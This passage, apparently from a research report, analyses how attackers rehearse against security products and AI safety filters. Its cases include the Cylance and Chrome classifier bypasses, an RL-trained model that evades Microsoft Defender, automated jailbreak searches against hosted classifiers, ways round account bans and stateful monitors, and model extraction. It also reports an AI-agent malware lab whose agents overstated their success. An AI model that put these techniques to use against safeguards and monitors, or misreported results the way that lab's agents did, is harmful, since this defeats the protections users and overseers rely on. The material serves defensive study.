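Some inputs work on many models because the models handle input in similar ways. Hackett and colleagues tested character-level disguises, which change how text is encoded but leave it readable to the AI model that the guard protects. One disguise got past every guard they tested on every attempt. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that several guards share a weakness in how they inspect inputs too long to read at once.

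Long inputs are also a problem for models that review code. *Adversarial deception* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, tested seven language models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. The models caught nearly all the scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, where large amounts of harmless library code surrounded the malicious part. The effect of deceptive comments, by contrast, varied by model. Twenty comments cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while a thousand raised another's to 91%.

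Models can also share blind spots that no attacker created. Thornton found that some flaws, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations, often escaped the reviewers whatever the comments said. An attacker who knows this can choose such a flaw from the start.

In the formula, an input that exploits a structural weakness has a high transfer rate to every model with that weakness, including hosted ones. Public weights add less to the danger here than they do for inputs tuned to one model, because an attacker can find such a weakness by reading documentation or testing any similar product. A private copy is still convenient for checking that the input works. Neither hiding the weights nor switching to another model with the same limit fixes the problem. Running different models or policies in different places can reduce the reach of an input tuned to one of them, but an oversized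 file may get past them all until someone changes how they read large files.

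## Closed defensive products that attackers can install and test

An attacker trying to evade a commercial antivirus program may not need a surrogate model. Even if the vendor keeps the weights secret, the attacker can buy the product, run it on their own machine and see its verdicts.

### Criminal testing services

Keeping many antivirus products installed and up to date is tedious, so some criminals sell access to a ready-made collection. Customers of these counter-antivirus services upload a file and learn which products detect it.

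Scan4You, for years the largest known service of this kind, operated from at least 2009. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it had at least thousands of users. One user tested malware there that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States. Another used the service while developing the malware Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers. Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the arrest of the two main suspects, and a US court later sentenced its operator, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. The damage figures don't show how much harm the malware would have done without the testing.

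Legitimate scanning services also run a file through many antivirus products, but they share uploads with the antivirus companies and tell their users so. Scan4You promised anonymous uploads and no sharing. Malware writers had good reason to pay for this, because a vendor that receives a new file can add a detection for it before the attack begins, and the attacker's clean test result then no longer holds. Without sharing, the result stays valid for longer, and the attacker can test many versions without alerting vendors.

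Scan4You only partly kept its promise. According to Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted*, the operators had switched off the reports on scanned files that would normally go back to the security company. But Trend Micro could still see when customers checked whether security companies had flagged their web addresses, which malware authors usually did just before starting a campaign. Trend Micro collected these checks from 2012 onwards and in many cases blocked the addresses before the attackers could use them.

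Silent testing was also cheap. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* estimates that the whole service earned at most $15,000 a month in 2013. After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro saw no significant growth in address checks at the only major competitor still online, and concluded that most customers had stopped using public services. Those customers may have kept testing in private, which Trend Micro's data wouldn't show.

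AVCheck later became one of the largest services. US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized it and three related sites on 27 May 2025, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. The related sites offered "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. Such services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted. The FBI linked one of the sites to the Ryuk ransomware group and at least 37 other investigations.

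A customer of such a service has to trust whoever runs it. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* reports that police gathered key evidence on AVCheck's users as well as its administrators, and set up a fake login page to confront and warn users. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports the arrest of a suspected operator in January 2026. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that the 33-year-old man had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, and that Dutch police arrested him at Schiphol Airport.

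### The Cylance bypass of 2019

An attacker with an installed product can also take it apart. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber did this with Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) says the researchers chose Cylance because anyone could get the product and many people regarded the company as a leader in the field. The researchers said they were not AI experts.

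Cylance had encrypted the model and obscured the program's code. But the program had to decrypt the model to use it, so everything needed for decryption was on the customer's machine. The researchers also found the component that scored files and made it score any file they chose. This gave them a private test that returned a score from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.

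The model used about 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended only on the text inside it. Cylance had also added a short list of exceptions that could override the model's result, and this gave the researchers a clue to what might raise a file's score. They found that adding text from one harmless program raised scores greatly, in one case taking a well-known hacking tool from −852 to 999. They ran altered files on machines protected by Cylance and confirmed that no other part of the product stopped the files.

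In its strongest form, this universal input made 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) pass. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives a rate of about 85%, but CERT/CC was passing on a reported figure, so this isn't independent confirmation. Cylance's own tests gave 50%. Cylance may have used different malware, which could explain much of the gap.

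The difference between the two rates matters less when an attacker has an installed copy. The attacker can test each altered file and send out only those that pass, so a 50% rate in testing doesn't mean half of the real attacks fail. CERT/CC concluded that the effort would be low at either rate, since even an unskilled attacker could alter a file without rewriting the malware.

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July, the day Cylance says it learned of the problem. Cylance released an automatic patch on 21 July. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the flaw. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific addition Skylight Cyber had found, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar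 attacks.

On 7 September, almost seven weeks after the patch, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they couldn't check this. Both accounts could be true if the July patch had reached only business customers, though CERT/CC's notice makes no such distinction. The same update included the full addition, which the researchers had previously withheld. If they were right about the home edition, its users were now worse off than in July, because anyone could copy the attack.

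Vendors still ship encrypted detection logic to their customers. In March 2026 the research group InfoGuard Labs published a study of the rules that Palo Alto Networks includes in Cortex XDR, its security software for company computers. VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports that the researchers decrypted the rules and found broad exceptions that could let attackers avoid a large share of the behavioural detections. These were rules rather than trained weights, but encryption similarly failed to keep them secret.

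### Chrome's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser had more than a billion users in 2016, and every copy contained a model for detecting phishing pages. The model scored each page on the user's computer. If the score was 0.5 or higher, Chrome asked Google's servers to check the address more thoroughly. Otherwise it treated the page as legitimate, so a phishing page with a low enough score avoided the servers' check.

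Liang, Su and colleagues extracted this model from the browser in 2016 (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*). It consisted of 2,130 weighted rules, and the weights were readable in the computer's memory. Google had hashed the features used in the rules, turning each into a code that can't be directly reversed. The researchers hashed large collections of likely words and addresses and looked for matches. Within about a dozen hours they had recovered 80.8% of the features, which revealed 84.8% of the rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter.

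Alterations of this kind could spoil a page's appearance or stop the page from working. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems with the attacks in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*. They also tested how much an attacker needed to know about the model. One version used the rules and their weights, another only the rules, and a third only the score the model gave each page. All three succeeded every time, in less than a second per page on average. Hiding the rules and weights therefore made no difference to the success rate once the attacker could read scores in private.

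Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also got past TrafficLight, a closed Bitdefender product whose design the researchers didn't know. So attackers could use the copy in Chrome as a stand-in for another vendor's filter.

Lei and colleagues proposed a defence that compares a page's structure with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test. But it works only if a filter has already caught a similar page, and an attacker who rehearses in private may never put the original version online.

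By 2023 Google had added a second model, a neural network that examined a screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues copied this model from the browser's memory. Google had shipped it in a compact form that couldn't calculate gradients, so the researchers rebuilt it in one that could. They then altered 135 real phishing pages that the new model had detected, and all of them got past it. The changes would have been hard for ordinary users to notice. The 2016 technique still worked on the older model in 2023.

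Miao and colleagues also found that two simple defences let the new model detect most of the altered pages again. However, an attacker could extract the improved model from the browser too.

Google has since split some of the work between the user's device and its own servers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes a feature in which Gemini Nano, a small language model on the device, reads a suspicious page and extracts signals such as its apparent purpose. For users who have turned on enhanced protection, Chrome sends these signals to Google's servers, which combine them with other information about the site to produce the final verdict. Running the first step on the device is useful because the average malicious site lasts less than ten minutes, and some sites show an innocent page to Google's crawlers.

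An attacker can still practise on the local model, but this no longer reveals everything that determines the outcome. The step before the model may be the weak point, because Chrome runs the model only when a page does certain things typical of tech support scams. A page that avoids them won't reach the model or the servers this way. Google's team acknowledges that exploits may exist, including instructions hidden in a page to mislead the model, and says it is working on solutions.

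### Training an AI model on Microsoft Defender's alerts

Attackers can also learn from a product's verdicts without taking the product apart, and an AI model can do much of this learning. Outflank, which sells evasion tools to professional security testers, described an experiment by its researcher Kyle Avery in *Training Specialist Models* (2025). Avery trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model with 7 billion parameters, to write small malicious programs that Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for company computers, would not flag. Avery did not have Defender's weights.

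The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the malicious program worked and on the number and severity of Defender's alerts. An earlier stage of training had used ordinary programming problems and some examples of malware. Avery removed the few examples that evaded Defender, so the model had to learn evasion by trial and error.

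Avery's slides for a talk on the experiment, *Training Specialist Models*, put the computing cost at $1,350, with $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. The two stages took 69 hours on eight H100 chips. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of $1,500 to $1,600. It also reported that the work took Avery about three months. That time was probably worth much more than the computing.

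The finished model fully evaded Defender in just over 8% of attempts. Windows Central reports rates of 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, a general model about 100 times as large, and less than 1% for Anthropic's Claude. These were the general models of early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Avery stopped training because of the cost, while the model was still improving.

An 8% success rate is enough for an attacker who can test each program first, because each attempt costs a fraction of a cent to generate. If attempts were independent, eight would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.92^8). The real figure may be lower, although Avery found that eight attempts worked substantially better than one.

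The experiment used seven attempts at each of 455 tasks, or 3,185 programs if training went through the tasks once. Avery collected Defender's alerts through an API, so Microsoft could in principle have noticed a customer whose machines kept running new malware.

### When vendors can see the tests

Many companies now use endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch what programs do on a computer and normally report to a central console. *Top Tier Target*, published by the EDR vendor SentinelOne, identifies direct and unmonitored access to the installed software as useful to attackers, who can use it to test malware and look for ways around the product. Leaked material from the ransomware group Black Basta showed its members testing against products from SentinelOne and several competitors before launching attacks.

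According to SentinelOne, some attackers buy access to security products on criminal forums or use stolen passwords, and some groups have offered employees $20,000 or more for help. The ransomware group Nitrogen poses as real companies and buys genuine licences, usually from small resellers that make few checks. Services advertised as "EDR Testing-as-a-Service" also let attackers try out malware in semi-private environments. SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its installation credentials and cuts off leaked copies, which limits what attackers can do with them.

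An attacker who leaves the product connected may reveal far more than a file. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated an extortion case in which the attackers had installed old versions of Cortex XDR on their own virtual machine to test a tool for disabling security products. The machine was still connected to the victim's network, and through it the investigators could see the attackers' tools, files and browsing history. They identified a man and concluded with moderate confidence that he was one of the people selling the tool.

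Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a more recent case, a test lab that used AI agents and that the company linked to known ransomware and data theft operations. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* reported that the lab had separate virtual machines for testing against Sophos and CrowdStrike, and a third with no EDR product for comparison. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated the other agents, and people reviewed the results. The lab produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques.

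The agents reported that, after several rounds of changes, almost all the modules got past the EDR products. Sophos found that the lab's recorded output didn't necessarily support this, so the claimed success rate is unreliable. Sophos discovered the lab because one of the lab's machines appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts.

Both cases became known because the attackers made a mistake. Attackers who test on a disconnected machine leave nothing for a vendor to find, so published cases are weak evidence of how often vendors notice rehearsal.

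Whether an attacker can test unseen therefore doesn't depend simply on whether the weights are public:

| What the attacker uses | Public weights? | Can the vendor see the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Yes | No |
| Installed product, disconnected | No | No |
| Installed product, connected | No | Yes, if it reports them and someone looks |
| Criminal testing service | No | Only if the service lets something through |
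| Hosted model | No | Yes |

The work on Cylance and Chrome shows that secret weights make an attack take some extra effort, but they didn't stop a determined outsider in either case. For a defender who wants to limit rehearsal, where the product makes its decision matters more than whether the vendor has published the weights.

A vendor can make private tests less informative by running part of the decision process on its servers. An attacker who tests the product offline then learns only what the local part would do, and one who stays connected risks discovery. The drawbacks are that customers' computers are less protected when offline and that the vendor has to receive information about what is on them.

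## Testing against a hosted model: query limits and account monitoring

An attacker can usually rehearse against a hosted filter by opening an ordinary customer account with the provider, without touching a victim's systems. The attacker pays for each test, has to stay within a rate limit, sees only what the provider chooses to return, and leaves a record. The price and the rate limit are minor obstacles. The record can be a serious obstacle, but only if the provider can link the attacker's queries to one another.

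### Scores and bare verdicts

A provider can hide how close an input came to passing by returning only "blocked" or "allowed". This verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when the two answers are equally likely. If a filter blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs the attacker tries, the average answer carries about 0.0015 bits, so the attacker needs nearly 700 such tests to learn as much as from one evenly balanced test. A score can give the attacker more information because it can change even when the verdict doesn't. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that searches against image classifiers often need tens of thousands of queries when they use only verdicts. They add that a provider can easily weaken searches that use scores by truncating the scores or adding noise.

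The most direct comparison on defensive models used only 50 blocked requests. Li and colleagues searched for changes that would get these requests past Jev, a hosted classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities, and past OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra acting as a judge. With access to the probabilities, the search succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against Astra. With only the decision, it succeeded on 4 and 14. Hiding the probabilities therefore made no clear difference to the success rate, though successful searches on Jev took a median of 6 queries instead of 4.

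This is weak evidence that scores don't matter. The search allowed at most eight queries per request and chose from a fixed pool of nine phrases, so it had little room to use a score. The researchers had also picked the blocked requests closest to the threshold, where a bare verdict is most likely to change. Some of the 14 successes against Astra may be luck, since Astra changed its verdict on 7.5% of requests when the researchers resent them unchanged, compared with 1% for Jev. Astra's probabilities were also just numbers it wrote into its answer, so they may be a poor measure of how close a request was to passing. A score that does measure this should help much more in a search that starts far from the threshold and runs for thousands of queries.

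### What a long search costs

Tests are cheap. Li and colleagues' whole search against Jev cost about five cents and took 200 seconds. The same search took 1,600 seconds against Astra, which answers more slowly. A filter's speed and low price benefit customers, but they also make it easier to rehearse attacks against it.

Long searches are affordable too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026, describes an automated search whose only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each input. It succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries ($330) and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000 ($210). The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. AISI recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many queries, and both companies have since added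 measures against this attack.

At those prices a query costs between 0.03 and 0.05 cents. The total of $330 is nearly 600 times the 57 cents estimated earlier for one search on an open guard model, although that search targeted a single request and AISI's results worked on a range of requests. A serious attacker could afford either. Expertise is a bigger obstacle for now, since a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's attack even with AISI's help. That obstacle may not last, because AI agents have already improved searches of open models without human direction.

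Rate limits mostly slow the attacker down. If a provider allowed one query a second per account, 660,000 queries would take one account about 7.6 days and ten accounts about 18 hours.

### How many accounts bans would use up

An ordinary attacker's accounts would not be exempt from bans, and AISI expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. A rough estimate of what this adds is

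accounts needed ≈ queries × share flagged ÷ flags tolerated per account

Suppose the filter flags half of the queries and the provider bans an account at its 50th flag. Then

660,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 6,600

and each account lasts for about 100 queries. If an account cost the attacker $1 to set up, the accounts would cost 20 times as much as the queries. At $10 each they would cost $66,000.

The assumption that half the queries draw a flag is reasonable. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, report about that share for existing attacks on image classifiers that rely only on the classifier's verdicts. This makes sense because an attacker learns most from a verdict when either outcome is about equally likely. The tolerance of 50 is more of a guess. Salmani and colleagues say the social network X suspends accounts after about 5 to 10 violations. At a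 tolerance of 10, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts.

Attackers can also try to trigger fewer flags. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes attacks on image classifiers that cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some of them needed far more queries in total. If the largest cut carried over to text, an attack that needed 6,600 accounts would need about 900.

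Daily limits then slow the extra queries. Salmani and colleagues give the example of a search that makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, it would lose only 10 accounts to suspensions. But X allows 2,400 posts a day per account, so a million queries would take about 400 accounts a full day. An attacker who kept ten accounts running would need about six weeks.

Linking accounts can hurt the attacker more than a lower tolerance does. If the provider can link accounts in groups of ten and counts each group's flags together, the attacker still gets 50 flags before a ban but loses ten accounts each time, so the total rises to 66,000 accounts. If the provider can link all the accounts, the search ends after about 100 queries.

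Bans won't stop an attacker who has enough accounts if the provider can't link them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training their own. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed this traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. If an attacker spread 660,000 queries evenly over 20,000 accounts, each would send 33 queries and draw about 17 flags. A provider that tolerated 50 flags per account would ban none of them. A reseller might refuse to carry such traffic, though, because the flags would put its other customers' access at risk.

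A stolen account can replace many new ones if it belongs to a large customer, because providers have to tolerate more flags from large customers. A company with 0.1% of its queries flagged reaches 50 flags after 50,000 queries without doing anything wrong. If a large company's account could draw 500 flags before the provider reacted, the attacker would need only 660 such accounts, although stealing that many would be hard.

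Counting flags hardly works for many security products. A company that sends its incoming email or suspicious files to a hosted detector expects many of them to be malicious, so the provider can't treat the flags as misconduct and has to look at how the queries relate to one another.

### Spotting a series of similar queries

A search keeps making small changes to an input, so its queries tend to resemble one another. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed training a model to recognize such series, and found that it easily detected the best attacks of the time. The approach is called stateful detection because the detector stores earlier queries. Anyone with several accounts could beat the original version. Blacklight, a 2022 detector, instead compares each query with a database of past queries from all accounts.

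*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) then introduced a way for existing searches to adapt to Blacklight. Lee and colleagues tried it with two searches on 20 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The first got past Blacklight on 35% of the photographs and the second on 55%, taking on average about 23,000 and 41,000 queries when they succeeded. Without a detector, the searches need roughly 20,000 to 24,000 and 30,000 to 35,000 queries, so where the attack worked, Blacklight added relatively few. Neither search succeeded on smaller and simpler images.

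The newer search method in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) was even harder to detect. Blacklight caught none of its attacks, but 95% to 100% of those made with competing methods.

Blacklight also raises false alarms when harmless queries look alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) traces both weaknesses to comparing each new query with earlier ones individually instead of examining the whole series. Making the comparison stricter or looser doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the share of attacks that a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

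Lee and colleagues try to ease this trade-off with a second check. When their detector finds a series of similar queries, it checks whether the classifier's scores depend on earlier scores in the series. They do in an attacker's search, because the attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, but mostly don't in a series of stills from a security camera. The researchers tested this by hiding attack queries among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of which were camera stills. The table gives the average results over five attacks on ImageNet photographs.

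| Detector | Attack queries caught | Harmless queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

The camera stills make this a hard test for Blacklight, which would raise fewer false alarms on a service that rarely receives near-identical images. Even so, the new detector caught attacks better than either version of Blacklight. It identified a search after about 45 queries on average, or about 20 for the simpler images, long before the search could have succeeded.

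The adaptive attack that had beaten Blacklight never succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries. One reason is that the detector compares queries using a secret random value, which the provider can easily replace, as Kerckhoffs wanted for keys. But each search was tested on only 20 photographs, and an attack that really works 14% of the time would still fail on all 20 about 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the newer search that Blacklight had failed to detect at all. As of 2026, an attacker has easy ways past the older detector, while the newer one has withstood the attacks its developers tried.

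### Text queries and attackers with several accounts

All of these results concern images, where similarity is fairly easy to measure. It is harder to measure in text, because two passages can express the same request in completely different words, or differ by one word and have opposite meanings.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test on text. It evaluates AdvGuard, a monitor that looks for attempts to extract the hidden instructions a company gives its AI application. Extraction has a different aim from evasion, but both can involve many related queries that look harmless individually. AdvGuard first checks each query alone, then maps which queries in a session resemble one another and classifies the shape of the map. It caught 91% to 100% of the attacks, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless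 cases, and took about 33 milliseconds per query. Two attacks that learned from its responses recovered the exact instructions at most 1% of the time.

A false alarm rate of 3.4% is low for an experiment but troublesome for a busy service. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real attack. An alarm could give a provider reason to investigate, but would hardly justify a ban.

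AdvGuard also assumes that all of an attacker's queries arrive in the same session, and Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) covers such attackers. Its monitor groups related conversations from different accounts and passes the few suspicious groups to a second AI model, which judges whether each group is a coordinated attack. Because the second model checks only a small share of the traffic, it adds little overhead. This method caught misuse earlier than a standard monitor, but the paper concludes that it "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem.

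Account monitoring is difficult partly because similar queries from ten accounts could come from one attacker or from ten students with the same homework. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests this by keeping the queries the same and changing only who is behind them, so the provider cannot distinguish the two cases by analyzing the queries alone. Strong identity checks would help, but they would exclude some users and reduce privacy for everyone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) is more optimistic about ordinary measures, noting that each new account requires money and effort from the attacker and that constantly switching accounts may itself look unusual.

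### Providers that caught attackers practising

The most detailed public case is the 2024 extortion case described earlier, though it involved an installed product, Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, and not a hosted model. Unit 42 obtained copies of the attackers' tool from their test machine, along with recordings of it running against several companies' products. The investigators found that the tool was a lightly modified version of public code, and they found the account that sold it to other criminals by subscription on underground forums. They also shared their findings through the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, so that other security companies could protect their customers.

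It was less useful to the first victim because Unit 42 arrived only after the extortion attempt had begun. The attackers' tests on old versions of Cortex XDR may also have been a poor guide to the current version, and their attempt to bypass it failed.

Anthropic's case is closer to rehearsal against a hosted model, though the accounts were collecting training data, not looking for inputs that a filter would miss. Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata helped Anthropic connect accounts to one another and to particular companies. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm the link. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, of over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw the campaign redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

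The smallest campaign involved just over 150,000 exchanges, less than a quarter of the number of queries in AISI's search of Anthropic's classifiers. A provider can therefore recognise a series of that size even when each query looks harmless. A search that triggers the filter half the time should be easier to notice. But an attacker who needed only a few thousand queries might finish before anyone connected the accounts.

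A provider that catches a rehearsal on a hosted filter could learn more than Unit 42 did. The attacker has to send the finished input to the filter to find out whether it works, so the provider's log contains it. Once the provider has linked the attacker's accounts, it can look for the queries that passed the filter and block them, perhaps before the attacker has used them on anyone. The provider must keep its customers' queries long enough to search them, which some customers will not accept for their email or source code.

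## Copying a hosted model in order to practise on the copy

An attacker who doesn't want a provider to notice a long search can copy the hosted model and search the copy instead. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing, although the attacker never gets the original weights. The attacker sends the target a varied set of inputs, records its verdicts and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The attacker then searches offline on the surrogate and sends only finished inputs to the target for a last check. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the target, but the attacker needs enough queries to cover the complexity of what the target does.

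Copying saves queries only if the attacker has enough inputs to prepare. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, spent up to 4,000 queries on copying each antivirus product they studied. One of their search methods needed 210 queries for every malicious file. If each file prepared on the copy needs just one final check, copying takes fewer queries for n files when

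4,000 + n < 210n

which is true from 20 files upwards. This assumes that practising on the copy works as well as practising on the original, which it usually doesn't.

### Why a faithful copy can miss the useful errors

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same verdict:

fidelity = inputs on which they agree ÷ all inputs tested

It differs from accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right, because a faithful copy of an inaccurate detector also copies its mistakes.

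An attacker cares whether the copy and the target agree on harmful inputs that the target lets through. These inputs are rare, so they hardly affect the average agreement between the two models. Suppose a detector misses one of 100 malicious files and its copy misses a different one. The two agree on 98 of the 100 files, but no file gets past both.

Copies tend not to reproduce the target's errors. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers and found that the copies reproduced the classifiers' correct answers much better than their mistakes. This is probably because any well-trained model can learn the patterns behind correct answers, while many mistakes are specific to one model.

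Researchers also usually measure a copy's fidelity on ordinary inputs, but an attacker's search uses altered ones, on which the copy and the original may agree much less often. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether high-fidelity copies behave like their targets.

However, a copy doesn't have to be exact to be useful for practice. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), approximate copies of an image classifier's weights worked about as well as exact ones for preparing attacks, while a separately trained surrogate did worse. But that paper studies how to recover weights from a device's power consumption, which a customer of a hosted model can't measure.

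### Copies of antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia copied four commercial antivirus products that returned only "malicious" or "harmless". Their best copies agreed with the products on 96.9% to 99.0% of test files. The products classified 96.9% to 99.9% of the files correctly, so a list of the right answers would have agreed with three of the products more often than the best copy did, and with the fourth about equally often. A copy can therefore reach 97% agreement by detecting malware accurately, without learning anything specific to the product.

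The researchers then altered malware until it got past the copies, and tried the altered malware on the real products. The table shows results for the more successful of two search methods, with ranges covering four kinds of copy.

| Product | Original malware missed, offline | Altered malware missed, offline | Original malware missed, online | Altered malware missed, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
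| AV1 | 11% | 43–44% | 11% | 40–42% |
| AV2 | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 1–2% |
| AV3 | 23% | 51–53% | 0.7% | 17–18% |
| AV4 | 18% | 22–24% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

Practising on a copy helped a lot against AV1 and AV3 and very little against the other two. AV3 and AV4 were much better at catching the altered files when they were online. Being online let the products both download updates and consult their vendors' servers, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The other search method raised the offline miss rates by less than ten percentage points. That fits an earlier result, summarised in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), that at most 7% of attacks developed against machine-learning classifiers also worked against commercial antivirus.

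More accurate copies were barely more useful for practice. The simplest kind of copy agreed with AV1 on at most 79% of files and the best kind on 97%, but AV1 missed 43% of the malware prepared on the first and 44% of that prepared on the second. Public malware detectors, which the researchers had not trained on any product's verdicts, were about as useful for practice as the copies. On these figures, an attacker would have gained little from copying these products instead of using a public detector. Rigaki and Garcia still think copies are the better choice because a fixed public detector becomes outdated, which is plausible.

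Searching on the products worked better than searching on copies, but it was very slow, and most of them quickly detected the altered malware once the products were online. The main advantages of a copy are speed and privacy.

### Copying and searching together

*The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) combined copying a model and practising on the copy in one program. MEME (Malware Evasion and Model Extraction) alters malware, trains a copy on the target's verdicts, practises on the copy, and then returns to the target. Training took 2,048 queries per target, and the final test needed more. MEME was tested against three published detectors and a copy of Microsoft Defender running without an internet connection. It evaded them at rates from 32% to 73%, with a rate of 59% for Defender.

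The copy accounts for only part of the attack's success. The same learning method without a copy did 5 to 10 points worse, and random changes alone got past Defender about 40% of the time.

MEME's copy of one detector, a neural network, gave the same verdict as the original on 98.4% of files, but the two shared only four of their ten most important features. This detector was the hardest of the four targets to evade. For the easiest target, fidelity was slightly lower, at 97.3%, but nine of the ten features matched. Feature overlap may therefore be a better guide than fidelity to how useful a copy is, though MEME measured it on only three detectors.

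Some attackers may not need a copy. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to evade Android malware detectors by practising on a stand-in built from separate data, without using any of the target's verdicts. The program learned a general strategy for choosing changes to a file and deciding when to test them. Across 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target, it evaded the target 78.8% of the time, with an average of 7.4 queries per file. When the stand-in was the same type of detector as the target, it succeeded 96.6% of the time with 3.6 queries. Choosing from the same changes at random succeeded 59.4% of the time across all pairings, so the learned strategy added about 19 percentage points.

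At 7.4 queries per file, using 4,000 queries to make a copy would reduce the total number of queries only after about 625 files. But these were research detectors, and commercial products with several layers may be harder to evade this way.

### The guardrails around three chatbots

Chatbots are harder to copy for this purpose because an outsider often can't tell whether the chatbot itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the protective behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the copy. It answered prompts, the commercial system rated its answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The method started with 3,600 jailbreak prompts in one experiment and 4,200 injection prompts in another, then generated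 new prompts from those on which the copy and the original had differed most. The paper doesn't give the total number of queries, but reports an API cost below $85.

The main result, a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, comes from a multiple-choice test of values. Two systems could give the same answers on that test but block different requests, so the rate doesn't measure fidelity in the sense used here.

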